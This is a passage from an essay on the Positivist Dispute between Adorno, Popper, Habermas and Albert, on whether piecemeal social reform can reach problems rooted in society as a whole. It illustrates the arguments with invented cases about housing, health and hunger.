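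Adorno's example was section 243 of Hegel's *Philosophy of Right* (1820). Hegel says there that wealth grows fastest when people come to depend on one another for more of their needs and producers meet those needs by general methods. The same development divides work into narrow jobs, and the people who have to do them become dependent and fall into distress. In shoemaking, for example, each village at first has a shoemaker who makes whole shoes for the neighbours. Then a manufacturer starts to make a few standard kinds for the whole country and earns a large profit. Each factory worker does one operation, such as stitching soles, and has no other trade to live by when demand falls. The profit and the distress have the same origin, so no improvement in the theory of shoemaking will remove the conflict. Adorno added that people can still understand the conflict rationally by grasping why it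 is necessary.

Adorno's examples of "contradiction" make most sense if he meant a conflict that a single process produces. A process can make some people rich and others dependent, but this is not a logical contradiction, because both statements can be true. Popper's later paraphrase leaves out Adorno's claim that the conflict has a single source. That claim matters to a reformer because, if the harm comes from the same source as the benefit, a measure that deals only with the harm may have to be repeated indefinitely.

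It does not follow that such measures fail. A government could let the manufacturer make the profit, tax it and support the workers who lose their jobs. Hegel considered remedies like this two paragraphs later, in section 245, which Adorno did not quote. If the rich or the public authorities simply support the poor, Hegel argued, the poor live without working, which goes against their sense of independence. If the authorities give them work instead, they produce more goods when there are already too few buyers. He concluded that civil society, despite its excess of wealth, is not wealthy enough to prevent poverty. Anderson, in *Hegel's Solution to Poverty*, reads this as claiming that welfare policies and industrial regulation eventually exhaust themselves in what Hegel called a "bad infinity", a series in which each step leads only to another of the same kind. On this reading Hegel thought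 that poverty would end only when ethical life returned to the economy, and especially to the way people consume, which is very different from a workers' revolution.

Section 245 of Hegel's *Philosophy of Right* makes a stronger case against small reforms than anything else close to what Adorno said at Tübingen, but half of its argument has an obvious gap. A government can pay people to build roads or teach children, and their wages then create buyers without adding to the stock of unsold goods. Hegel wrote decades before any state ran a national insurance scheme, so he could not know how much such measures would achieve.

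Adorno's other example was liberal society, which implies freedom and equality, although unequal power determines how its members deal with one another. A researcher who wants consistent statements might remove the contradiction from the description by defining "liberal" more carefully, but Adorno thought this would hide a contradiction in the society itself. Following Hegel, he wanted critics to measure a thing against its own concept, which he called immanent criticism. For instance, a country may guarantee every worker the freedom to refuse a job, but a worker without savings in a town with one employer has to take what that employer offers. Popper would have agreed with this criticism, because he too wanted the state to protect the economically weak.

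Popper and Adorno differed over where a critic's standards come from. In his fourteenth thesis, Popper granted that nobody can strip scientists of their values without destroying them as human beings and as scientists. He asked them to keep the question of whether a claim is true separate from the question of whether it is useful for other purposes, such as human welfare, national defence or personal gain. Adorno accepted that Popper had seen a real difficulty, but rejected a fixed division between what is and what ought to be. He said that an idea of the just society arises from criticism, as a society becomes aware of its contradictions. He also disliked the way most sociological projects accepted the ends set by public and private administrators. A sociologist working in this way might compare two training schemes for a council to see which places more people in work, without asking why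 the town has so few jobs. Popper's theses neither forbid nor require the sociologist to ask that further question.

### Trial and error, and the experiment nobody could run

Adorno welcomed open, experimental thinking and said that it needs a playful element, but he hesitated to adopt "trial and error" as a maxim or to treat criticism as a search for "attempted solutions". The phrase came from the natural sciences, he said, and people used it against every thought that they could not test. He preferred to say that criticism, if it goes far enough, may already imply its own solution. This is plausible when the fault is specific. If the critic complains that workers have no say in closing a factory, the remedy is fairly plain. The remedy for the conflict in section 243 is much less clear, because that conflict involves markets, machinery, property and the division of labour, and Adorno did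 not say which of them should change.

Adorno then made the claim that his opponents would attack most often. He said that probably no experiment could convincingly demonstrate that each social phenomenon depends on the totality of society, because that whole shapes the phenomena in advance and can't be reduced to a particular experimental arrangement. He nevertheless called this dependence "more valid than any findings" that can be verified beyond doubt in a particular case.

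He was right about experiments, in which researchers compare cases that have some feature with cases that lack it. Suppose two similar towns each have 500 unemployed people, and only one runs a training scheme. After a year, 200 people in that town have found work, against 150 in the other. The scheme may account for the extra 50. But the comparison doesn't show why 300 people in one town and 350 in the other still have no job, because whatever keeps them out of work may affect both towns alike. To measure the effect of the whole economy this way, the researchers would need a third town outside it.

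A theory can also be tested without an experiment. Astronomers cannot experiment on the planets, but they tested Newton's theory by calculating where the planets should be and checking. On Popper's account, a critic can refute a claim by deriving a conclusion from it and finding that the conclusion is false. Researchers could compare countries that organise production differently, or one country before and after a major change. Countries differ in many ways, so the results would be less certain than those of a good trial, but some results could still count against a theory.

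As Adorno stated it, his claim that each social phenomenon depends on the whole can hardly be tested. One independent phenomenon should be enough to refute it. But he had already told the meeting that market societies contain countless non-capitalist enclaves, such as the family, and that many parts of society keep a relative independence. He also said that such enclaves become what they are only in relation to the totality from which they deviate. A household whose members charge each other for favours would then confirm the power of exchange, and so would one whose members give freely, because it would count as a refuge from exchange. Adorno's point about experiments was sound, but here he went beyond it and protected his claim from any evidence. This is harder to excuse because, in the discussion, both he and Popper accepted the name "negativists", meaning that they saw the task of empirical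 research as critical correction. Adorno gave no example of a finding that would correct him about the whole.

In Adorno's defence, Popper also relied on a principle that he did not test. Situational logic works only if researchers assume that people act appropriately to their situation. *The Critique of Social Reason in the Popper-Adorno Debate* explains that Popper recommended this assumption as a good policy for building models, and considered it neither a necessary truth nor a testable hypothesis. The parallel is limited, because a model built on Popper's principle can fail, as the letter about Charlemagne shows. Adorno could say that the idea of the whole also leads to questions with definite answers. He came close to this in the discussion, when he said that a critical theory of society constantly raises questions for empirical research that the researchers could not have formulated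 on their own.

That is a reasonable defence, and Adorno's example of the workers who no longer regard themselves as workers illustrates it well. But it means he must give up the claim that the idea is more valid than any verified finding, because a guide to good questions cannot be more valid than the answers. Cameron Day, who compares Adorno and Horkheimer's methods with those of present-day sociology, counts their "necessarily totalizing approach to theorization" among four features that are still novel in the discipline. That novelty may be a reason for sociologists to try the approach, but they can find out whether it leads to anything true only by looking at the answers.

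A reformer could work from a narrower claim, for instance that training the unemployed will not change their number unless there are more vacancies. This claim is about how several institutions fit together, and it could turn out to be false. Nobody at Tübingen discussed a claim this narrow. Dahrendorf listed the lack of any detailed analysis of particular theories among the reasons many people left disappointed.

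### The closing exchange

Politics came up late, when Peter Ludz, a member of the audience, accused Adorno of retreating to a position that Marx had left behind. Adorno largely accepted the description. He said that changes in society had almost inevitably forced critics back to the standpoint of the Left Hegelians, the radical philosophers of the 1830s and 1840s whom Marx and Engels had ridiculed. He gave three reasons. First, Marx's theory had hardened into dogma. Second, in that form, the idea of changing the world had become an "atrocious ideology" that justified oppressing people. Third, telling people a theory could no longer rouse them to action, because of what people had become and because conditions ruled out the actions that Marx had expected soon. For these reasons, he said that only a liar would behave as if he could change the world tomorrow.

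Popper called this pessimism and thought it was the inevitable disappointment of people who had placed too much hope in a utopia or a revolution that failed. Those content with small steps could be optimists, he said, and he counted himself among them. The German term for his approach, *Fussgänger-Vorgehen*, means going on foot. He described himself as an old representative of the Enlightenment and a pre-Hegelian liberal, and he blamed Hegel for destroying liberalism in Germany. He argued that people who want to improve the world have to distinguish what is from what ought to be, and that this distinction had disappeared after Hegel. He also thought it conceited to suppose that we know a great deal about the world. He said that we know nothing and must therefore be modest, and "since we are modest, we can be optimists".

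Popper's diagnosis did not answer Adorno's reasons. Popper, who had broken with Marxism himself, agreed with the first two. He could have disputed the third with evidence, because it is a claim about what people will do under present conditions. Instead he attributed Adorno's view to Adorno's supposed feelings, although he had argued earlier that day that a critic should examine the claim and treat the background of the person making it as a minor matter.

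Popper's move from modesty to optimism also needs the premise that small steps add up to a real improvement, because modest people may avoid disasters and still achieve very little. He had argued for this premise elsewhere but not at Tübingen. Adorno's pessimism doesn't rule out worthwhile reforms. Even if nobody can transform society now, a health insurance law may still be worth having, and he gave no opinion on such measures. Popper could have been right about what reformers can achieve in the next few years, and Adorno could have been right that any change to society as a whole was remote.

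Dahrendorf wrote that the purpose of the topic became visible only at this late point. Certain views of knowledge and of what sociology is for belonged together with certain moral principles that had political consequences. Popper knew that such links exist. In a passage quoted on the Telos Press blog, he found it disturbing that political hopes and utopian dreams may unconsciously inspire even the abstract theory of knowledge. Dahrendorf doubted whether Popper and Adorno could have agreed even on a procedure for settling their differences.

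Neither of them called for revolution. In his address, Adorno said that the hope of guiding society through sociology was naive, unless sociologists meant to supply plans to totalitarian rulers, and Popper could have said the same. But Adorno also said that sociologists who give up on a theory of society as a whole do so out of resignation, because they despair of changing it. Popper thought Adorno was the one who was resigned. If the town's council had asked them about its training scheme, Adorno might well have supported it, while insisting that it did not change the process that made people dependent on such narrow jobs. Popper would have replied that this kind of process works through particular institutions, which people can change one at a time.

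## Habermas and Albert on what small reforms can reach, 1963–1968

Dahrendorf ended his report on the Tübingen meeting by noting that the speakers had referred only loosely to the problems of working sociologists. In 1963 Habermas gave the Frankfurt side a more definite position in "The Analytical Theory of Science and Dialectics", an essay for Adorno's sixtieth birthday. He argued that tested social knowledge could reach only parts of society. Albert attacked the essay in 1964 in "The Myth of Total Reason".

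Habermas wrote about "social techniques" rather than reform as such. These are rules for producing a chosen result, which people can draw from tested laws about society. Popper's reformer relies on such techniques, so whatever limits them also limits the reformer. This is a small inference, because Habermas named Popper among those who wanted to use social techniques in planned political action.

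Neither Habermas nor Albert worked through an actual reform, so an invented example may help. A city has an old quarter where 10,000 families live in damp, crowded rooms. As a trial, it moves 200 of them to dry flats on the outskirts. Two years later, doctors find chronic bronchitis in 20 of these families, compared with 50 of 200 similar families who stayed.

### Why tested knowledge reaches only parts

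Habermas started from the practical use of tested laws. If researchers know that damp rooms cause bronchitis, they can predict where illness will be common. A city that wants healthier families can turn this prediction into advice and move them from damp homes to dry ones. Habermas accepted that sociology could help administrators in this way.

He held that researchers can make such predictions only about fields they can isolate, where relations stay the same and sequences recur. Damp and bronchitis meet these conditions fairly well. The city has thousands of damp rooms, lungs respond to them in much the same way, and doctors can compare families who differ in little besides damp.

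Society as a whole does not meet the conditions, because it exists only once and its earlier stages do not come back. Nobody can return the city to 1900 and let it grow again without private landlords to see whether the old quarter would still be damp. Habermas concluded that social techniques extend only to "partial relations between isolable quantities". He thought more complicated connections escape this kind of control, whole societies most of all. On this view, the city can learn how to make 200 families healthier, but it cannot learn in the same way why it houses 10,000 families so badly when it has the builders and bricks to do better.

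Popper would have accepted much of this. He had named almost the same conditions in a 1948 lecture, where he argued that astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, while modern society is none of these. But Popper applied the conditions to long-range prophecy, such as Marx's. He thought an ordinary scientific prediction needs less, because it is conditional on certain circumstances.

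Habermas extended the conditions to every prediction that people can use in practice, without defending the extension. A city cannot isolate its housing market, yet its officials may correctly predict that private rents will fall if they open 5,000 cheap flats. Albert pointed out in a footnote that researchers can use statistical methods to check a theory without an experiment.

The word "partial" can also mislead, because a single relation may still affect almost everyone, as interest rates do. Habermas gave good reasons to think that nobody can steer a society as if it were a single machine, but those reasons do not show that reforms can address only minor harms.

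His remark about more complicated connections is harder to answer, because a full reform can change surroundings that a small trial leaves alone. When the city moves 200 families, the landlords of the old quarter hardly notice. When it moves all 10,000, the landlords may sell their land for offices, and small shops that depended on the families may close. The city cannot learn of either effect from the trial. A careful reformer could move 200 families, then 1,000, then 3,000, and look for new effects each time. This works if the effects build up gradually, but less well if the landlords do nothing until most of their tenants have left and then all sell at once.

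### System and totality

Habermas traced the limit on small reforms to the kind of whole that society is. Researchers live in the society they study, and so do the people who made their categories. He thought that researchers who study a system by linking variables, such as rent, wages and people per room, treat those categories as if they came from outside. For example, the city may define a home as overcrowded if it has more than two people to a room, a figure inspectors may have chosen because they could enforce it. A family with enough rooms but no protection against eviction does not appear in the overcrowding statistics.

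A study of the totality would begin with what people mean by a home, a fair rent or a good neighbourhood. Habermas called this kind of interpretation hermeneutics. He wanted researchers to go further, because people's ideas depend partly on interests and conditions they have not examined. If tenants call a damp room good enough, the researcher should take them seriously and then find out whether they have ever had the chance of anything better.

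Habermas admitted that he could not state the difference between system and totality directly, because he thought formal logic would dissolve it and dialectics, the Hegelian way of thinking through contradictions, would go beyond it. So he described the two kinds of social science "from outside", by contrasting how each relates theory to its object, to experience, to history and to practice.

Albert regarded this as evasion. The American philosopher Ernest Nagel had distinguished several meanings of "whole", and Albert complained that Habermas had ruled out only two of them before setting Nagel's work aside. Albert suspected an "immunization strategy", a way of protecting an idea from criticism by putting it beyond analysis. He made the same complaint about Adorno's remark that no experiment could show how each social phenomenon depends on the whole. Albert thought nobody could test this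 claim because Adorno had explained neither the whole nor the dependence, and he guessed that it meant little more than that everything is somehow connected.

Habermas defended the concept of totality by saying that no finding can confirm or refute the concept of a system either, since no number of tested laws proves that society really is a set of linked functions. Albert asked, in effect, whether Habermas would let a systems theorist use the excuse he had made for himself, that the concept would prove correct as the analysis went on. Albert also thought that people test statements, not concepts, and this reply is more useful to a reformer. A city can test the claim that new flats bring down rents without testing the concept of a housing market. In the same way, "totality" could remain rather vague if the claims people made with it were definite. Albert saw no reason why dialecticians could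 not turn their thoughts into theories that make such claims, and Habermas's 1963 essay does not give one.

Habermas and Albert also disagreed about everyday experience. Habermas wanted theory to grow out of the experience people have before they do any science. Albert accepted this experience as a source of ideas but pointed out that it includes inherited mistakes. The families in the old quarter, for instance, might believe that bronchitis runs in the blood. Albert accused Habermas of valuing "pedigree over performance" and found his method more conservative than critical. This is partly unfair, because Habermas wanted researchers to criticise people's ideas as well as learn from them. But Albert also asked how a researcher gets from what people mean to the "objective meaning" of their situation, and Habermas had not described a procedure. Without one, tenants who reject the researcher's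 account of their lives cannot show that it is wrong.

Habermas also wrote of historical laws that hold for a single epoch and shape everything within it. Albert wondered how a statement about one unrepeatable process could be a law. Habermas could have answered that a statement about industrial cities with private land markets, though limited in range, covers hundreds of cities, so researchers can look for exceptions. But that would make it an ordinary theory with a narrow field, and Albert would not have objected to it.

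### Means, ends and side effects

Habermas took his most practical argument from the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, who had criticised the usual division of work between politicians and experts in a 1933 essay. On the usual view, the politician chooses an end and the expert says which means will achieve it, and the expert can remain neutral because only the choice of end involves values.

Habermas pointed out that this division of labour has three conditions. People must not care about the means for their own sake, they must be indifferent to the side effects, and the end must not itself be a means to something else. He held that practical life normally meets none of them. In the example, moving house is only a means, yet many families care about staying near the neighbours who mind their children and lend them money. The side effects matter too, because old people left behind lose their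 visitors. Health, the end, may also be a means. If local employers pressed for the scheme to reduce sick days, they may judge its success differently from the families.

Habermas concluded that forecasts alone cannot answer a practical question. Following a suggestion by the economist Paul Streeten, he asked for "programmes", strategies for getting from one whole situation to another in which means, ends and side effects fit together. He thought that anyone who reflected on this would have to turn to dialectics.

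Albert had himself been recommending Myrdal's essay to his colleagues for ten years. He agreed that the problem was real but denied that dialectics would solve it. To reach any solution, he wrote, people must sometimes set the whole aside, "temporarily at least". The city cannot find out whether dry rooms reduce bronchitis if it insists on considering wages, friendships and land prices at the same time. Albert thought that people who refuse to separate problems have to solve all of them at once, and therefore only hint at solutions.

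The example supports Albert up to a point. Once the city knows that dry rooms help, it can deal with the loss of neighbours as a further problem. It might move five streets of 40 families each, keeping each street together, and compare how often people visit and help one another. If bronchitis still falls and the neighbours still help each other, the city has met Myrdal's objection by ordinary means.

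In the same essay, Habermas called isolation inevitable for the purposes of analysis, so the dispute is narrower than the language on either side suggests. Both men thought that people must separate things to study them and that a decision must later take account of what the study left out. Albert thought people could do this by treating the omitted matters as further problems, each with its own tests, but Habermas thought the omission had already influenced the result.

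His reason was that researchers eliminate most possibilities before their neutral investigation begins. The city compared flats on the outskirts with staying in the old quarter. It left out buying the houses from the landlords and repairing them, and taxing land that owners keep empty. Habermas's own example was Max Weber, who classified cities and forms of rule to explain how modern Europe developed. Habermas objected only when researchers failed to reflect on their selection. He accepted that exact research could show that a researcher's guiding assumptions were incomplete or useless.

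That concession brings Habermas close to Albert, because it means that test results can correct a person's initial point of view. But a trial tests only the options it includes. If nobody tries repairing the old houses, the results from the flats can't show that repair would have been better. Albert could reply that anyone is free to propose repair, but in practice much depends on who can get a proposal onto the city's agenda.

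### Who chooses the ends

Habermas also argued that if scientists advise only on means, the choice of ends becomes arbitrary. That restriction implies decisionism, the view that our ultimate aims rest on decisions for which nobody can give further reasons. If only tested statements count as knowledge, and nobody can derive a value from them, then scientists can tell the city how to reduce bronchitis, but nobody can determine by reason whether health matters more than an old neighbourhood.

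Habermas found the same weakness in thinkers who otherwise had little in common, including the existentialist Jean-Paul Sartre and Carl Schmitt, a lawyer who had supported the Nazis. He warned that if people exclude questions about how to live from rational discussion, they may turn to myth for answers. He considered Popper more honest than most but thought his position had the same problem. In *The Open Society*, Popper had conceded that no argument can compel a person who refuses to listen to arguments, so rationalists must first adopt their attitude by a kind of faith. Habermas also argued that, in politics, anyone who wants to combine separate social techniques into a plan needs some view of where society is going. Popper accepted such general interpretations of history, comparing them to searchlights that pick out what interests us, but Habermas objected that on Popper's account people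 choose them arbitrarily.

Albert answered that Popper had distinguished a blind decision from one that people make knowing its consequences. He also denied that separating facts from decisions means cutting the connections between them. Scientists make decisions when they accept a theory, and they can discuss the standards they use. People who make practical decisions can study their situation and consider the likely consequences. The city can therefore criticise its own goal. If it learns that clearing the quarter would leave 2,000 old people without help, it has a reason to reconsider, even though the decision does not follow logically from the number.

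Both men also used guilt by association. Habermas placed Popper's position near Schmitt's. Albert replied that Schmitt had later moved towards a doctrine of "concrete order" that a Hegelian lawyer welcomed in the Nazi period. He added that dialectical accounts of reality are often popular in totalitarian states, and that Polish Marxists had to give ground to the logicians of the Warsaw school once fairly free debate was possible. These facts may be worth knowing, but they do not settle whether reason can judge ends.

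Habermas had better evidence in his own research, though he did not use it in the essay. Corchia (2015), in *The Frankfurt School and the young Habermas*, describes Habermas's 1958 introduction to a survey of Frankfurt students' political attitudes. Habermas argued there that the state was intervening in more and more areas of life while ordinary people were losing political influence to officials, parties and pressure groups. On this view, decisionism is a claim about institutions. Even if philosophers show that a city could discuss its goals rationally, the housing office may still settle them with the builders before the public hears of them. Popper's remarks on free criticism suggest that he would have objected to this as well. The remedy might be an ordinary reform, such as a rule that the office must publish its options before it decides.

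Habermas hoped to replace arbitrary choice by justifying practical aims from the "objective context" of history. Albert's strongest objection was that Habermas had given no way of doing so, which left the choice as arbitrary as any other but harder to recognise as such. He called totality a "fetish" that lets people present their decisions as knowledge. Suppose a planner says that offices should replace the old quarter because the city needs the taxes. Residents can dispute the figures or suggest another site. If she says instead that the development of the city as a whole requires the offices, they have much less to argue with.

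Habermas was not such a planner, and he insisted that a theory of history must stay open to the future and reflect on its own aims. But he did not explain how people in the residents' position could contest a claim about society as a whole. Albert thought the deeper problem was the wish to justify aims at all. He argued in his trilemma that the search for a final justification must fail, so he recommended that people criticise proposed aims instead.

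### What changed in the second round

Habermas replied in 1964 with "A Positivistically Bisected Rationalism", meaning that his opponents had cut reason in half. He said he objected to how positivists interpreted empirical research, not to the research or its results. He also denied that he was offering a new method alongside the established ones. This made his position easier to defend but less promising to reformers. They need a way to find out why, for example, a city houses people badly, and Habermas was now offering reflection on other people's research.

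Habermas widened the range of experiences that might count as a test. He mentioned moral feelings, hardship, personal crises and the changes of attitude that come with reflection, and he gave the relationship between a psychoanalyst and a patient as an example. A family in the new flats may have healthier lungs and still feel that the move has damaged its life, and a city that counts only cases of bronchitis will miss this. A piecemeal reformer could ask the families how they feel, but Habermas had more than a questionnaire in mind, since a patient in analysis may come to see things that he would have denied at the start. However, Habermas declined to compare the merits of different kinds of test, and he did not explain how a whole city might go through anything like an analysis.

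In passages that Corchia quotes from the 1964 reply, Habermas also wrote that people live as members of groups whose identity they have to keep building up, destroying and remaking. This raises questions that social techniques leave out and that technical information cannot settle. The people of the old quarter, for instance, may have to decide whether they want to remain one community. Doctors and surveyors can tell them what they would give up by doing so, but only the residents can decide, and they will probably decide better if they understand how the quarter came to be as it is.

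This suggested a different answer to where ends come from. Habermas had already argued in "Dogmatism, Reason, and Decision" (1963) that anyone who enters into a rational discussion accepts some standards by doing so. In his reply to Albert he added that criticism moves back and forth between people's arguments and their attitudes, so that a good discussion can change what its members want. If that is right, people can reason about ends without appealing to the course of history. Albert had objected that Habermas took the discussion for granted and passed over Popper's problem of why anyone should join it. The objection also matters in practice, since the landlords of the old quarter may do better by staying away from a public meeting and speaking privately to the mayor.

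Habermas and Albert also argued at length over observation statements, the reports that scientists use to test a theory. Popper held that scientists finally accept such a report by agreement, as a jury agrees on the facts, and Habermas inferred that this agreement rests on a shared interest in controlling nature. Albert answered that a theory's usefulness does not reveal the motive behind it, since a theory may be useful because it is close to the truth.

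Harald Pilot called his 1968 criticism of Habermas "Jürgen Habermas' Empirically Falsifiable Philosophy of History". The title refers to an ambition Habermas had held since 1960, when, according to Corchia, he presented critical theory as having a practical political purpose and being open to scientific refutation. This ambition matters to the dispute about reform because a philosophy of history that evidence could refute would escape Albert's charge that Habermas's theory was immune to refutation. But Habermas would have had to say which developments would refute it, and in 1963 he had written that observation could not fully settle the central propositions of a dialectical theory. He could keep both positions only by separating the parts of his theory that evidence might overturn from the parts that guide the search for evidence. Later attempts to test claims about society as a whole depend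 on a similar separation.

### Albert's bridge principles

Albert gave his fullest answer to the charge of decisionism in his *Treatise on Critical Reason* (1968). In its third chapter, "Erkenntnis und Entscheidung" (knowledge and decision), he tried to show how facts can count against values. He accepted that nobody can deduce what ought to be from what is, and he held that value judgements are neither true nor false. Paitlová's Czech article on Albert and the neutrality of science, *Hans Albert a problém hodnotové neutrality vědy* (2013), explains that he nevertheless saw no gulf between knowledge and decision. Researchers choose their problems, evaluate the solutions and prefer one to another, so decisions are part of gaining knowledge. Conversely, he wanted people to treat their values as hypotheses that they may have to revise.

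Albert proposed bridge principles, rules that link statements about facts with judgements about what people should do, without deducing one from the other. The first is that "ought" implies "can", so a demand that nobody can meet loses its force. Suppose a party promises each of the 10,000 families a house with a garden inside the old quarter. If surveyors find land for only 3,000 such houses, the party must change its promise, even though the surveyors have made no judgement about what people deserve.

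The other principle, which Albert called the congruence postulate, rules out demands that depend on things with no place in our knowledge. Someone might oppose the new flats on the ground that the poor inherit vice and will ruin any home they receive. If vice is not inherited, the objection fails. The principle would also apply to a planner who appealed to the city's destiny.

Albert described two further ways of criticising values. When their factual beliefs change, people may discover that two of their aims conflict. For example, the city may want both to limit rents and to attract private builders, and then find that its limit keeps the builders away. Or someone may invent a new moral idea that makes an accepted solution look doubtful. For a long time, officials might think that they owed poor tenants only dry rooms. Once people suggest that tenants should help to design their own homes,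 the officials' earlier success looks incomplete.

Albert applied the same thinking to politics in the last chapter of the book. According to Siebel's review, also titled *Traktat über kritische Vernunft*, Albert saw politics as rational social experiment, in which people compare workable alternatives and supporters of different views argue about them. He thought this would happen only if institutions protected a variety of opinions. Rival groups are more likely than a single office to propose repairing the old houses, which answers part of Habermas's complaint that researchers exclude some possibilities in advance.

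Siebel doubted that the bridge principles could cross the gap between what is and what ought to be, if the gap was as deep as Albert supposed. He also argued that nobody can test anything without a standard. If Albert names a standard, such as how well a solution performs, then by his own trilemma he has to justify it. If he names none, he has made a decision without stating his reasons, which Siebel called decisionism.

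Albert's answer to the second objection is that he asked only for standards people are willing to question, not for standards they can conclusively justify. If the city measures success by cases of bronchitis and then hears complaints about loneliness, it can improve its standard by adding a measure of how often neighbours help each other, without ever proving the standard correct.

Siebel's doubt about the bridge principles is better founded. The two principles rule out only aims that are impossible or that depend on imaginary things. Suppose the city tries repairing some of the old houses and finds bronchitis in 30 of 200 families, compared with 20 in the new flats. The repairs are worse for health, but they keep neighbours together. Both plans are feasible and neither relies on a mysterious force, so the principles do not help the city choose between them. It can look for a third plan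 that does well on both counts, as Albert would recommend, but if there is none, it must decide which loss is easier to bear. The principles therefore leave open Habermas's question about who makes that decision, and after what kind of discussion.

### Questions neither side answered

Habermas's argument from isolation was that nobody can predict the effects of complicated changes because society happens only once. He did not see that this counts against transforming society even more than against building a new block of flats. He needed some other kind of knowledge to guide the larger change. He asked for programmes that would lead from one situation to another, but he did not write one or explain how studying the totality would have changed what a government should do. He also did not name an event that would have made him give up his claim that the contradictions people suffer from come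 from society as a whole.

Albert advised setting the whole aside "temporarily", which implies that people should at some point return to it, but he did not say when or who should do it. This hardly matters for a single scheme, because side effects will usually draw attention to whatever the reformers left out. It matters more when each scheme succeeds and the harm returns elsewhere. The city might cure the damp, then improve the trams, then limit the rents, while wages stay low and new families move into the worst remaining rooms. Albert would have treated these rooms as the next problem. He did not say how many times a city should do this before it concludes that it has been working on the wrong problem.

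## Reform or revolution: the dispute in politics, 1968–1971

Albert had not said how many repairs a city should make before concluding that it was working on the wrong problem. By 1968 many West German students had reached that conclusion about their whole society. Their protests had spread after June 1967, when a West Berlin policeman shot and killed a student, Benno Ohnesorg, at a demonstration against the Shah of Iran's visit. Many of the students had read the Frankfurt School and wanted to know what to do about the ills it described.

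Herbert Marcuse, who had worked with Horkheimer in the 1930s and stayed in the United States after the war, followed the protests from California. In a May 1968 lecture, published as *Herbert Marcuse and the Student Revolts of 1968* (Marcuse, 2021), he said that the movement in Paris had begun "quite innocently" as an attempt to reform the university.

Such an attempt could turn into something larger. Suppose that 400 students crowd into a university seminar meant for 40. The university hires more lecturers, and after two years a typical seminar has 60 students. A reformer who followed Popper would call this progress, check whether the students were learning more, and move on to the next problem.

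According to *Die Weltanschauung der Neuen Linken* (1968), a critical account of the student left, Rudi Dutschke, the best-known speaker of the West Berlin students, saw a new form of fascism in every institution of late capitalism, including factories, universities, schools and churches, and no longer in one party or person. If he was right, making seminars smaller would still leave them part of a fascist institution. The political scientist Ossip Flechtheim warned him that stretching the word so far was dangerous. If every school and church is fascist, the word no longer distinguishes a country where critics may publish from one where the police arrest them.

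Many on the student left also saw determined reformers as their main opponents. They suspected that any reform the existing order allowed was bound to strengthen people's mistaken faith in it. On this view, improving a seminar does harm, because students who are content with it may stop asking what the university is for.

### What Adorno wrote about specific solutions

Adorno did not share this suspicion of reformers. Albert had complained in 1964 that dialecticians were too fastidious for "specific" solutions and had to make do with hints and metaphors. In his introduction to the volume he and his colleagues published in 1969, Adorno replied that "arrogance towards specific solutions is alien" to dialectical theory, and that the theory does not allow itself "to be silenced by them".

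The reply to Albert is the best evidence of Adorno's position on small reforms. Albert had been writing about solving problems in general, so applying the reply to politics is an inference, but a small one, because Popper and Albert treated reforms as attempts to solve problems. Adorno never calls such measures useless or harmful in the introduction. He refused only to let a successful measure end the criticism of society.

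Elsewhere Adorno called for much more, writing that people must change society "simply to prevent a relapse into barbarism". His clearest example is hunger. He argued that while a society cannot produce enough for everyone, nobody can simply declare that all must eat. But once it can feed everyone and some still starve, he thought, the need for "the abolition of hunger through a change in the relations of production" follows from the situation itself. Marxists use "relations of production" to mean chiefly who owns and controls the means of producing things.

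Popper also wanted governments to fight hunger, so the two men differed only about the remedy. A country might grow enough grain for its 50 million people while five million go hungry because they cannot pay for it. The government could give those five million food vouchers and leave every farm with its present owner. If the vouchers work, hunger ends without the change that Adorno thought necessary. Adorno could reply that the poor would depend on taxpayers, who may withdraw their help in a slump. That risk is a good reason to protect the vouchers by law, and perhaps to want a larger change too, but it does not show that hunger can end only through that change.

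Adorno himself gave a reason for doubt. A few pages earlier he had written that the masses feel superfluous and powerless, but hold on to the fact that the system "cannot let them starve" if it is to survive. If so, the existing order already had a motive to feed people at home. He may have been thinking of hunger in poorer countries when he wrote about the relations of production, but he did not say so.

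### Why he thought solutions might not last

Adorno gave two explanations of how a reform could succeed and still leave the source of the problem in place. One concerns economic crises. Marx traced profit to labour, so he argued that as firms replace workers with machines, the rate of profit tends to fall, which leads to crises. Adorno took this as his model of a social law, although he admitted that it had become hard to recognise. He said that the system itself prescribes the efforts to prevent or postpone a crisis, and that nobody could be certain they would work indefinitely. He saw signs of a "slow inflationary collapse".

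An anti-depression budget, one of Popper's examples of a small reform, is meant to prevent a slump. Adorno's account has a weakness that Albert could have pointed out. If preventing a slump only counts as postponing it, no number of good years can count against the theory. But Adorno was more definite here than he had been at Tübingen, because he said the trouble would take the form of rising prices. West German prices did rise faster in the years that followed, by about 7 per cent in both 1973 and 1974, but the economy did not collapse.

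Adorno's other explanation concerns the organisations that win reforms. He wrote that in such a society nothing survives unless it takes on the society's own forms, and he mentioned the growth of bureaucracy in workers' parties. A trade union that bargains with a large company, for example, needs officials, funds and long contracts. Its officials then have their own reasons to avoid a strike that would endanger these. Adorno wanted empirical sociologists to study in detail how this adaptation draws in people whose long-term interests conflict with it. A reformer could use the results, for instance to decide whether union members should elect their officials more often.

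Adorno also discussed the protests. In 1967 many people in West Berlin reacted to the students with rage, saying that they demonstrated instead of working and wasted the taxpayers' money. Adorno noted that the nationalist newspapers printed the same slogans. But he thought that these papers strengthened attitudes their readers already held, and would have had little influence if they had not appealed to those attitudes.

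Students were demanding at the time that the state expropriate Axel Springer, the publisher of several of these papers. Adorno did not comment on the demand in the introduction, but his analysis suggests that expropriation would have had limited results. He thought the papers strengthened readers' hostility to the students, so he had reason to expect some improvement if the company were broken up, but the discontent that readers were taking out on the students would have remained. A researcher could have looked for an improvement by comparing opinion in towns before and after a paper closed.

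### The "open society"

Popper defended what he called the open society, whose members may criticise and change their institutions. Adorno objected that Popper's own logic contradicted this ideal, because it required "close regimented thought" in the form of a deductive system. This is a poor argument, because Popper valued deduction for helping critics find mistakes, and anyone can still reject the premises of a strict proof.

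Adorno had a better objection to Popper's view that competition and mutual criticism keep science objective. He replied that competition may reward what sells rather than what is good, and that universities tend to appoint people who agree with prevailing opinion. He thought Germany had no critical tradition, and that Popper's confidence expressed the "optimism of despair".

This matters for reform because Popper's method needs people who will report that a measure has failed. If a ministry pays for the study of its own scheme, and the researchers need another contract next year, they may be slow to report bad news. Popper could answer that this is a fault in particular institutions, which a government could correct by giving the money to an independent body. Adorno's remarks do not rule out such a correction, but they do show that Popper could not assume people would criticise freely merely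 because the law permitted it.

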